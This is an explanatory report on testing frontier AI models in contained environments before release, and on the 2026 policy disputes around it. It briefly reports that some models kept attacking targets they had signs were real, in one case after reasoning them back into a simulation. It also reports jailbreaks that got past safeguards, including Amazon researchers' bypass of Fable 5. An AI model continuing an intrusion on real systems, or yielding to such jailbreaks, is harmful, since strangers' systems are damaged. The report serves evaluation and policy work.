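# Testing advanced AI models in controlled environments before release: practice, limits and access to offensive capabilities

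## What is a controlled test of an AI model?

A controlled test of an AI model is a trial in which the people or organisations running it, called evaluators, limit what the model can reach and who can use it, and record what it does. Evaluators may work inside or outside the company that built the model. Governments and AI developers run such tests mainly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, like those behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude. Much of the testing happens before the public gets access, and much of it now concerns models' ability to break into computer systems. Production means the live systems through which users and organisations later use the model.

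One example, a model asked to break into a practice network, illustrates most of the vocabulary. An evaluator sets up a few machines, hides a piece of text on one of them, and gives the model access to another, along with a made-up story about who owns the network. The model writes a command, and the surrounding software runs it and returns the result. This repeats until the model finds the text or uses up its allowance. This is called a capture-the-flag task, and the hidden text is the flag. Security professionals trained on such tasks long before anyone tried them on AI. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, leaves the method open, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026); the model only has to break in and retrieve the flag.

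A single task of this kind usually tests one skill. To measure a whole intrusion, evaluators build a cyber range, a simulated network of several machines. In "The Last Ones", a range used by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), the model must complete 32 steps to take over a corporate network, starting with reconnaissance. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. However, nobody defends the network and the model is not penalized for triggering alarms, so AISI would not conclude that it could take over a well-defended network.

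All of this should happen in a sandbox, an isolated computer system that prevents a model's actions from affecting anything outside it. Containment is broader and covers every technical and organisational measure that keeps the model's actions inside the test, including blocking the internet connection and having people check that it is blocked and read the logs. Telling a model that it has no internet access does not block the connection. In three of Anthropic's tests, the machines had internet access because of a misunderstanding with a contractor, even though the instructions stated that the model had none. A controlled environment is the sandbox together with the decisions about who may use the model and what the evaluator records.

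### Capability, propensity and safeguards

Testers can use the same practice network to examine whether the model can break in, whether it tends to stay within bounds while doing so, and whether the public version would refuse to help a criminal do it.

Capability is what a model can do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". A model can therefore have a capability but fail to show it because the prompt was unclear, a tool was missing or the run ended too early. Elicitation means using prompts, tools, time or further training to get the best performance a model can give.

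How long a model is allowed to work can change the result by itself. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, evaluators capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under that cap, and solved the sixth on every attempt once the cap was removed. Capturing a flag proves that a model can do it, but a model may miss one only because the evaluator stopped early or something else got in the way. AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on industrial equipment. Mythos Preview at first got stuck in the range's ordinary office systems and failed, so AISI learned little about its skill with industrial controls. A later version of the same model finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

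Propensity is what a model tends to do with the abilities it has. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that it needs a different kind of scale from capability, because a model can have too much of a tendency as well as too little. The paper provides test material for 28 tendencies, including risk aversion and competitiveness, on a scale from −3 to +3. Each test item has a lower and an upper bound, and a model should pass when its tendency lies between them. For example, a model with too little caution attacks any server it can reach, including a stranger's, while a model with too much will not even scan the practice machine it was given.

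Anthropic obtained unplanned evidence about propensity when three of its models, in separate tests, encountered signs that their targets were real. One model continued, another continued after its reasoning returned to the conclusion that everything was simulated, and the third stopped. All three had already shown that they could break in, so a capability score would not have distinguished them. Anthropic cautions that these were isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison. There are still few deliberate tests of propensity. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a coding model from Meta, includes a test of honesty, which it presents as an initial step.

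The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines safeguards as protective measures meant to prevent an AI system from causing harm. For hacking, they include refusals that the developer trains into the model, filters that screen requests and answers, and monitoring of accounts. To test them, an evaluator poses as a criminal and asks for help with a break-in. If the model refuses, the evaluator tries jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round the safeguards. American and British government evaluators did this in 2024 with an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that the American team got past the built-in safeguards in most cases with jailbreaks that were already public. The same evaluators measured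 the model's hacking skill separately and found it modest.

### One skill for attack and defence

An offensive capability is an ability that someone can use to attack, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, even if it also has major defensive uses. A defender has to find a flaw before repairing it, and often has to show that an intruder could exploit it. Those two steps are also most of what an attacker does, which is why companies hire penetration testers to break into their networks. A tester differs from a criminal in having the owner's permission and in what happens to the findings afterwards, but neither difference is visible in the commands the model types. A developer that made its model refuse every request to use such abilities would turn away security staff as well as criminals.

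Refusals are therefore also a poor measure of danger. If a filter stops the run against the practice network, the evaluator learns that the filter works on that request but not what the model could do without it. The jailbreaks of 2024 showed that filters can fail, and a thief who copies the model gets it without the developer's filters. Evaluators therefore ask for a reduced-safeguard version, which lacks some of the public version's filters, monitoring or refusals. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* confirms that developers frequently supply such versions to the US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

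The safeguards removed for testing vary. In the three tests mentioned, Anthropic had removed the filters and the usual monitoring but left the model's own safety training in place. It sometimes also uses "helpful-only" versions, which lack that training. Scores from the two kinds of model are not directly comparable, since a model that still sometimes refuses will look weaker than it is. In both cases, containment has to prevent harm that the missing safeguards would otherwise prevent. Anthropic says such testing is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

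### The regulatory sandbox

The European Union's AI Act also has sandboxes, but these "regulatory sandboxes" are legal arrangements for trying out a product under a regulator's supervision, and they may involve no technical isolation. The idea came from British financial regulation in 2016, according to *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a European Parliament briefing (Marcelin, 2026).

Article 57 of the EU AI Act also uses the phrase "controlled environment", but there the control is mostly supervision and paperwork. In a voluntary arrangement called a sandbox, a company and a national authority agree on a plan for developing and testing an AI system for a limited time before it goes on the market. The authority gives guidance and can suspend the testing. At the end it writes an exit report, which the company may use to help show that its product complies with the Act. A company that keeps to the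 plan and follows the guidance in good faith faces no administrative fines for infringing the Act, but it stays liable for any damage to third parties. Spain's sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 systems from the Act's "high-risk" category, which covers uses such as hiring and policing. An amendment in July 2026 extended the deadline for other member states to set up a sandbox to 2 August 2027, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

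Article 60 of the EU AI Act covers a third arrangement, testing in real-world conditions outside any regulatory sandbox. The provider of a high-risk system tests it on real people in the setting where it is meant to be used. The provider needs an approved plan, and where national law allows it, the plan counts as approved if the authority does not respond within 30 days. The test may last six months and be extended once for six more. Participants must normally give informed consent and can withdraw at any time, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

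A hiring tool can meet those conditions, but a break-in could hardly do so, because nobody can undo the leak of a customer database. The practice network falls under neither arrangement. The Act does not apply to research and testing before a model or system reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions, according to a clause reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

### From sealed test to general release

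Between the sealed practice network and the public lie several stages, and more people touch the model at each.

| Stage | Who uses the model | What can be observed | Who can be harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed test | Evaluators | Every command, against targets the evaluator built, in runs that can be repeated | Nobody outside if containment holds; strangers who never agreed to take part if it fails |
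| Internal use | The developer's staff | Long stretches of ordinary work, with real files and real mistakes | The developer, and its customers through its code and data |
| Staged release | Selected outside users | Performance on real, defended systems, as far as users report it | Those users, and others if someone abuses or leaks the access |
| General release | Anyone, attackers included | Use at full scale, including uses no evaluator thought of | Anyone |

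A sealed test produces the clearest record of a model's behavior, but under the least realistic conditions. Evaluators can rerun a practice break-in ten times with one setting changed, but they chose the targets, and no real administrator is trying to throw the model out. After general release, the conditions are real, but the developer sees less of what happens. It can see what a user asked for, but seldom what the user did with the answer. If the developer has published the model for download, it may not even see the request, and it cannot take the model back.

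In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a few selected users first and to more users later, to get some of the realism while limiting who is exposed. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes how Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, alongside an initiative of more than $100 million to secure critical software. A related measure, trusted access, lets vetted users keep using capabilities that the developer withholds from the public. Neither measure lasts indefinitely. AISI expects that access to today's controlled capabilities "may diffuse over time". This spread, called capability diffusion, can happen through access, theft, copying or independent development.

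The stages also do not always follow a strict order. CAISI tests models both before and after release. A test result applies only to the version tested. AISI had already reported on Mythos Preview when it received a newer version, which finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 for the earlier version.

### From voluntary promises to hacking tests, 2023 to 2026

Testing before release began as a voluntary commitment. On 21 July 2023 the White House announced a set of such commitments from seven companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, as reported in PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023). One was to have people inside and outside the companies test the security of their systems before release. The think tank CNAS (2023) pointed out that where the commitments mentioned particular systems, they covered only models more powerful overall than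 the industry frontier at the time. Models already on sale were therefore excluded.

That November, around the international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, the British and American governments each announced an AI Safety Institute. In 2025, the British institute became the AI Security Institute, and the American one, which is part of NIST, became CAISI. The American institute had announced research and testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

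The US and UK AI Safety Institutes published their first shared results on 19 November 2024, for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) highlighted that the institutes ran "separate but complementary tests", so "joint" is a slight overstatement. The tests covered hacking, biology, software development and safeguards. In hacking, the model solved 32.5% of the American team's 40 public security challenges, compared with 35% for the best comparison model. It solved 36% of the British team's apprentice-level tasks, compared with 29% for the best comparison model. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes a second exercise that December.

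No model completed any of AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview completed 73% of them. Anthropic began its own hacking tests in February 2025 with 40 challenges, and when it searched its records for escapes in July 2026, it had 141,006 runs to check. The American government widened its programme in the same period. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow testing in classified environments. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. US Executive Order 14409 defines a "covered frontier model" as one whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold.

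## Why test dangerous capabilities before release?

The argument for testing before release has six premises. Some capabilities could cause severe harm. Release is hard to undo. If a model's first real trial happens in production, people who never agreed to take part bear the risk. Developers have reasons to test too little. Governments know things that developers do not. Finally, early knowledge of what a model can do gives defenders time to repair their systems. People who accept all six can still disagree about whether tests should inform a government or let it block a release. Several of the premises support informing the government much better than they support letting it block a release.

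### Severe and irreversible harm

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of severe software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Concern about the model dominated that month's meetings of finance ministers and central bankers in Washington, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn*. Officials were alarmed that the model could chain several flaws into one attack, on its own and at a scale beyond human hackers. American Banker's *Global regulators weigh cybersecurity reality of Mythos* explains that banks are exposed because many depend on the same few cloud providers. A flaw at one provider could therefore affect many banks at once.

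Much of this evidence came from the developer or from undefended practice networks. One European bank executive told reporters in Washington that it was "too early to know". Leicht expects serious misuse sooner or later, but conceded in *Locked Down* (August 2026) that the dangerous episodes so far had come from inside the laboratories and that wide diffusion had not yet caused visible harm. By December 2026, Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, had written in *AI safety can't wait* that AI-enabled attacks had broken into services and taken them down during the year. The premise is only that some capabilities could cause severe harm, and it holds. Doubt about how severe the harm would be is a reason to test, though a weak reason to block anything.

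How hard a release is to undo depends on what the developer releases. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that others can run and modify it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on such open-weight models, points out that nobody can contain them after release and that users can retrain them to get round the built-in safeguards. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, an article in the online magazine AI Frontiers, objects that precaution falls hardest on open development and that some proposals in the US Congress would make even downloading certain models a crime. This objection is serious, but it does not make published weights easier to recall.

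The premise holds only in a weaker form for models that run solely on their developer's servers, because a government can undo their release, although doing so is disruptive and incomplete. *Microsoft’s Brad Smith on Washington’s AI policy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export-control law to make Anthropic withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from the market worldwide. Fable 5 was back in early July, but a British lawmaker complained that hospitals and researchers had lost crucial technology overnight. Withdrawing a model also doesn't fix the flaws that attackers have already found with its help.

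### Learning from public use

An attacker can use an AI model against a hospital that never bought it, whereas faulty software usually harms the company that bought it. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, had this risk to third parties in mind when he called for rules that prevent "AI risks being externalized" (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Microsoft warns AI companies can’t be trusted to police themselves*).

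The main alternative is to learn through gradual public release. The developer releases a model slightly more capable than the last one, watches how people use it, fixes what goes wrong and then repeats the process. Millions of users find failures that no evaluator thought of, and society gets used to each step. An earlier essay, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, makes a similar case for open models, arguing that broad participation brings in more people with different expertise who can identify and counter threats. Rob Thomas of IBM applied the idea to Mythos in April 2026, arguing that security improves more often "through scrutiny than through concealment".

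How well gradual release works depends on how much harm the first failure does. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice, the developer can correct it after a few complaints. If a model lets a criminal break into a payment system through an unknown flaw, the developer can correct it only after the theft. Gradual release also depends on steps small enough to learn from, but Leicht and Phillips-Robins of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, warn that new capabilities often emerge unexpectedly (*The Next Mythos Moments*, 2026).

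Public use is therefore a reasonable way to learn about most of what a model does. For offensive capabilities, the argument about risk to third parties still holds, although sealed tests can also put them at risk, as Anthropic's three runs against real targets showed. Testing before release reduces the number of people who can cause harm while developers learn what the model can do. It also works well with a staged release that starts with defenders.

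### Developers' incentives and governments' knowledge

Smith wrote in December that many people who build frontier models worry about whether anyone can control them, yet their companies "keep rushing forward" for fear of losing ground to competitors (Sataua, 2026, *Microsoft’s president compares AI’s most dangerous capabilities to nuclear power*). The companies face an ordinary collective action problem. A company that delays a model for another month of tests bears the whole burden of the delay, while everyone whose systems stay safe benefits. Leicht and Phillips-Robins note that leading developers have suggested a coordinated slowdown but acknowledge that none of them could bring it about alone.

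Developers sometimes restrict access to their models without being legally required to. In April 2026, Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, and days later OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on security work, only to vetted organisations. Developers have reputations to protect, and some of their staff care a great deal about safety. But this restraint lasts only as long as each company chooses, and outsiders have trouble checking it. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, called voluntary reports from AI companies "insufficient" and asked for mandatory incident reports that the government can investigate.

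Review can also make developers' incentives worse. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that executives who learn their next model is unusually good at designing pathogens might hesitate to tell the government if the last company to report something similar had its product banned. They are right about the incentives, but that is a reason for a rule that binds all competitors equally and lets a company predict what will happen if it reports bad news.

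The claim about government knowledge holds for only a handful of bodies. An agency that knows from classified reporting how foreign hackers work can build a more realistic test than a company can, and CAISI, the American testing centre, also has experience from dozens of evaluations. But Leicht and Phillips-Robins write that most other American agencies "sorely lack" CAISI's expertise, and they judge that neither the government nor private evaluators are ready to test models at scale before release. They fear that intelligence agencies, which have a bias toward secrecy and little experience of domestic regulation, would fill the gap. In April most European financial regulators had not been able to test Mythos at all, and the US Treasury was still asking for access. Developers have good reason to send their models to the few bodies with relevant knowledge, but this does not show that governments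 in general are competent to decide which models the public may use.

### Time for defenders

Of the six premises, this one has the most direct support from 2026. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and the security company Palo Alto Networks used a private version of Mythos to find and repair flaws before attackers could exploit them. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think such defenders may have needed only a few weeks of lead time.

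The lead time helps only those who get it. Anthropic first shared Mythos with about 40 companies through its Project Glasswing. Jim Zemlin, who runs the Linux Foundation, observed that the people who maintain open-source software, on which banks also depend, have never had the budgets of large security teams. He warned of a transition period in which attackers might gain an early advantage, and wanted access to the best tools "evenly distributed". A fix also protects no one until it is installed, which can take a while at a bank that runs decades-old software. A few weeks help little against biological threats, because vaccines and stocks of protective equipment take far longer to prepare. A government would have to start on them before it had a dangerous model to test.

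Within those limits, the premise still supports giving the government early notice of new models, which does not require letting it block their release. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher quoted by the advocacy group Encode, suggested that informing regulators before release might be preferable to giving them a veto. She said it would have been better if the US cybersecurity agency CISA had received Mythos early and worked with the operators of critical infrastructure. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, backs a similar proposal, under which developers would give CAISI access to models with materially new capabilities a few weeks before public release.

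### How financial authorities reacted

Financial authorities were among the first officials outside the AI field to respond to Mythos, and their requests mostly concerned banks. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said in New York in mid-April 2026 that the model could "crack the whole cyber risk world open". He wanted regulators to work out urgently how well it could find and exploit flaws. Bailey also chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities across 24 countries and jurisdictions. By 20 April the FSB was collecting information from its members about the risks (Noonan and Hertzberg, 2026, *Global Financial Watchdog to Share Insights on Anthropic’s Mythos*). In May, Bailey asked Anthropic to brief the FSB on what the model had found (The Next Web, *AI-driven cyber attacks are now the top risk to the financial system*).

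Bailey wanted someone to assess the model but did not demand a compulsory test before release. He was openly unsure when rules should be introduced. He said in Washington that if they come too early, they may miss their target and distort the technology's development, and if they come too late "things can get out of control". By the end of August he had moved closer to a position on release. In the Financial Stability Board's *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2026), he asked authorities to support "safe and responsible model release and deployment on a global basis".

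Canada's banking regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), emailed technology and risk chiefs at banks and insurers on 29 April. The email named Claude Mythos, although regulators seldom name products. It said that models like Mythos "significantly compress the timeframe for effective risk mitigation", meaning that institutions have less time to fix a flaw before someone exploits it. It also set out practices for finding and fixing weaknesses faster. *Canada's banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Reuters obtained the email under Canada's access-to-information law. Parts were blacked out, so OSFI's exact recommendations are only partly public.

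The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the eurozone's largest banks, asked for much the same. Statement's *AI Is Reshaping Cyber Threats, ECB Warns Banks to Act* (2026) reports that Frank Elderson, a senior ECB official, argued in May that banks without access to Mythos had even more reason to hurry. CPO Magazine's *ECB Warning to Euro Banks* reports that Luis de Guindos, then the ECB's vice-president, said later that month that banks were broadly not ready and should spend more on defence and timely repairs. American regulators had set no formal expectations by then, according to Pape's *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* (2026), although the Treasury secretary and the Federal Reserve chair had called in the heads of the largest banks in April.

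On 7 July, Buch (2026) set out the ECB's demands in *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, giving bank chief executives until 31 October to submit a plan with named responsibilities and deadlines. In the short term, banks should repair more flaws, and do so faster, improve their monitoring, and check whether their suppliers could keep up. Buch's closest advice to model testing was that banks should assess AI-based tools thoroughly before using them to look for flaws. She also postponed an annual questionnaire by five months so that banks could concentrate on the work. The banks' lobby group AFME had asked for short-term regulatory relief in May, in *Frontier AI* (2026).

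These authorities have power over banks but little or none over AI developers, which probably explains much of what they asked for. Christine Lagarde, the ECB's president, said in April that she knew of no governance framework for such models. The reactions show that serious institutions accepted the premises about severe harm and time for defenders, but they are weak evidence for compulsory testing because hardly anyone proposed it.

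### Delay, licensing and use behind closed doors

Delaying a release has drawbacks even when the reasons are good. Security staff wait longer for a tool that could help them, and competitors abroad may catch up. A delay of a few weeks may do little harm, especially if defenders already have the model. An open-ended review is a bigger problem because a company cannot plan around it.

By the summer of 2026, there were concrete grounds for the worry that review would turn into licensing. The executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary review and expressly avoided licensing. Within weeks, the government had forced Anthropic's models off the market and pressed OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted. It had published no criteria for choosing those partners and no standard for either decision. *License to model* (2026), by the law firm HSF Kramer, put "voluntary" in quotation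 marks because the request was backed by the threat of export controls. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the result a "de facto" licensing system and noted that the administration had still not published its framework.

Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House National Economic Council, wanted to go further and proposed that developers prove a model safe before release, as drug companies do with medicines. Leicht and Phillips-Robins object that such licensing could stifle innovation, and that if the process is arbitrary, a company's relations with the government may matter as much as the safety of its model. The James Madison Institute fears that officials would hold models "hostage for political concessions". This objection applies fully to a review that relies on a secret standard and an improvised power, but much less to a short test with published criteria,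 a deadline and a right of appeal.

Another objection is that release may be the wrong moment to test. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, published in October by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must also cover risky uses of advanced models "behind closed doors". Developers use their best models internally before release, for weeks according to IAPS's *Scaling Securely* and for months according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier*. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) describes this internal deployment as a key source of benefits and risks. A test just before release comes too late to help prevent theft of the model during this period, misuse by an employee, or damage by the model on the company's own network.

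A longer review before release can widen the gap between the models a company has and those the public knows about. *If it's not safe for the public* (Brinton, November 2026) estimates from a chart of Anthropic's models that between February and September the internal models were about 5 points ahead of the public ones on a capability index, or 5.4 points including the period of Fable's withdrawal. Brinton would let laboratories use only publicly released models for their own research. That would close the gap, but it would give laboratories a strong reason to release early, which testing is meant to prevent. It seems better to tie testing to the model's capabilities and the start of serious internal use, and to test again before release if the model has changed.

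### Microsoft's case for mandatory tests

*AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), which Microsoft published on 8 December 2026 alongside Smith's post, makes the most detailed corporate argument for making such tests compulsory. It proposes three layers of testing: developers test their own models, qualified outsiders check them, and governments examine the most consequential risks. For models at what Microsoft calls the "true frontier", the government's test would have to come before release. Microsoft reasons that these models may have novel capabilities that people understand less well, and that government expertise and sensitive data are especially valuable for testing them. Smith added that voluntary disclosure was not enough, according to AsiaOne's *Microsoft president urges mandatory safety testing for advanced AI* (2026).

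Under the proposal, governments could halt a release until the developer had made the necessary safety improvements, which amounts to a conditional veto. Microsoft would address the worry about licensing by putting this power in a statute, which Smith wants Congress to pass in the first half of 2027. The law would set out graduated measures in advance, from requests for more information to limits on computing power. In July, Smith defended the government's action against Fable 5 but complained that the government had only one tool, export controls, and that businesses could not plan without rules.

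Microsoft also has money at stake. It has spent billions of dollars on AI and is one of the world's largest cloud providers. Smith said in July that foreign customers will not buy American services unless they are confident of "continuity of supply", and a predictable law would reassure them more than sudden bans. The plan would require cloud companies to verify who uses high-risk capabilities, which a large provider can probably afford more easily than a small one, though Microsoft offers to help the small ones. Microsoft also asks governments to build on practices already emerging in the industry, which would give companies like it considerable influence over the tests. Some of the plan is not self-serving. According to *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law* (Constantin, 2026), Smith told CNBC that by 2029 or 2030 the computing power for the most advanced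 work might belong in a national laboratory "rather than at a company like Microsoft".

The commercial interest is a reason to read the details of Microsoft's proposal closely. Microsoft would leave open-weight models out of the government tests, to spare smaller developers rules they cannot meet. Nobody can undo the release of an open-weight model, so the exemption makes sense only while these models remain well behind the frontier. Because the tests would focus on the "true frontier", a second developer could also reach the same dangerous capability a year later without facing the same test. Microsoft expects governments and industry to use the time between a breakthrough and its wider spread to strengthen the systems that attackers could target. Much of that work would fall to organisations such as the eurozone's banks, which de Guindos had found broadly unprepared in May.

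## What do governments require, and what do they only request?

Microsoft wants a law that makes government tests compulsory before release. The United States, Britain and the European Union have no such law. EU law comes closest. It requires developers of the most powerful models to test them, and lets the European Commission run its own tests and pull a model from the market. California requires developers to publish how they test. The British and US federal governments ask for access and depend on companies to agree. The American request is the hardest to classify, because ten days after President Trump set up a voluntary review, his administration used a different law to force two models offline.

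### Executive Order 14409, step by step

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) is an executive order, which is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and it puts no duty on AI companies. It was signed on 2 June 2026, and one section covers the release of frontier models. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA had 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the review. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The standards agency NIST, which runs the civilian testing centre CAISI, had only a consulting role.

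The agencies' first task was to develop a benchmark, a fixed set of tests for comparing models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The benchmarking process is classified. Developers and researchers see assessments "as appropriate", so a company may learn how its model did without learning exactly what the NSA measured.

The director of the NSA sets the threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The threshold is based only on hacking ability, so a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but mediocre at breaking into computers would fall below it.

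A developer can then ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, on agreed terms for confidentiality, security and intellectual property. News reports usually shorten this to "30 days before release", which is slightly wrong because the period ends when the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners", meaning selected organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order sets no interval between that step and public release. It also sets no minimum period of access, so a developer could comply by giving the government only a few hours. The order does not specify what the agencies or the developer should do if the model turns out to be alarmingly good at hacking.

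The government and the developer choose the trusted partners together to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. A separate section directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models "where appropriate". It does not define a trusted partner or set out how an organisation could apply to become one.

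Under the section's last clause, nothing in "this section" authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. The clause stops officials from reading a licensing power into the review, but because it covers only "this section", it takes away no power that an agency already has under another law. The order's general provisions expressly preserve such powers. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court against the government, so a company that felt forced into a licence would have to base its legal argument on something other than the order.

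The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the review could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. The service, which advises members of Congress, also notes that the order relies on existing budgets and that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems gives hackers a new target.

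### A framework for invited companies

The agencies met their deadline. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was complete but would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. They apparently had not seen the final version, since Semafor reported that they and Meta were still waiting for details before a White House meeting on 4 August. Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, also sent staff to that meeting.

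The order makes the benchmarking process and the threshold secret, but not the framework, which policymakers had expected to read. The official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". A day later, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), three people familiar with the discussions said the White House had no plans to publish the framework. Only participating companies would get the details. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that nothing had changed by 10 September, and the administration still had not published the framework in October.

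The public therefore knows little beyond the outline in the order. The framework should set the conditions under which the government handles a model during the 30 days and specify who the trusted partners are. Nobody outside the process knows whether foreign governments can be partners; the EU declined to comment, and Britain did not answer. Rozen (2026) reports in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that when Reuters asked about the tests, the White House official gave no details of the metrics or of how the government would report results.

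Publishing the threshold would show adversaries what the NSA considers dangerous, which is an obvious reason to keep it secret. A security reason for hiding the confidentiality terms or the rules for choosing partners is much harder to find. The secrecy also affects companies unequally. A small developer that nobody briefed has to decide whether to join a review without knowing its terms, while its largest competitors helped to edit them. Nolan (2026) reported critics' concern that Washington might be "quietly deciding who gets a head start in the AI race".

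### GPT-5.6 Sol and the list of approved customers

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model that summer, shows how a request worked before the framework existed. On 26 June, OpenAI opened the model to a small group of customers instead of the public. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities, and limited the preview at the government's request. OpenAI said it did not want this kind of limit to become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from defenders and others who needed them, but accepted it as the "strongest path" to a broader release within weeks.

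OpenAI said it had "shared" the participants in the preview with the government. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, describe a stricter requirement that the government clear each customer first. In practice, OpenAI sent names and officials gave feedback. Quartz (2026) put the number of partners at roughly 20. The government therefore approved customers for a preview on 26 June, but did not clear the model for public release.

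CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source confirmed to Axios that the administration had given a "green light" for a broad launch, and OpenAI released the model publicly two days later. A White House official disputed the term, saying in a statement quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

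The official was right about the law, since the limit on Sol rested on a request and OpenAI itself called its participation voluntary. The restriction ended with the public launch on 9 July and left no legal obligation. The statement is less convincing as a description of how OpenAI made its decision. Although OpenAI was free to choose, it launched Sol to about 20 customers, openly disliked doing so, and waited until government testers had finished. It also knew what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. By OpenAI's own measure, Sol had not reached the level of cyber risk it calls critical. In tests on the Firefox and Chromium browsers, the model found flaws and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack on its own.

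### Mythos 5, Fable 5 and the export-control letter

On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Fable 5 was the public version, with added safeguards against hacking. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that the company had about 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

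The government imposed the controls in response to a jailbreak in which Amazon researchers got round Fable 5's safeguards, used the model to find software flaws and had it write code to demonstrate an attack. Anthropic then found that weaker models, including GPT-5.5, could do the same, and about 80 security executives and experts signed a letter opposing the controls. Officials considered Amazon's findings sufficient proof of a national security problem. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, one official told Politico that the government had used the controls as "a last resort" after hours of pleading with Anthropic to cooperate had failed.

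The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that a particular export needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly about chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. The letters normally name particular customers or destinations, but this one applied to all foreigners worldwide.

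Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds cited in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia.

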